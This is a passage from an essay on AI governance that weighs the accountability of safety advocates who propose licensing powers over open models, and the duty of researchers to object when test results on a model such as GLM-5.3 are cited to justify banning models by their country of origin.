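Safety advocates are responsible for the powers they ask for. A licensing agency that can block a model for misuse might later block one for its origin, unless the law limits its grounds. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Critics can reasonably ask anyone who proposes this burden who will judge the evidence, what else that body may consider, and what a developer can do if it refuses. An advocate who doesn't answer these questions is asking critics to trust officials the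 advocate does not control.

Researchers also have some duty to object when others misuse their findings. If officials cited the tests of GLM-5.3 to justify banning every Chinese model, the researchers who ran the tests would be best placed to explain that the results concern one model's abilities, not where it was made. Staying silent would not make them insincere, but it would give open developers less reason to believe that cooperating with the next test will benefit them.

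Unlike the independent researchers, Amodei makes both arguments himself. He is therefore responsible for the evidence behind each, and for keeping them separate when he asks the government to act.
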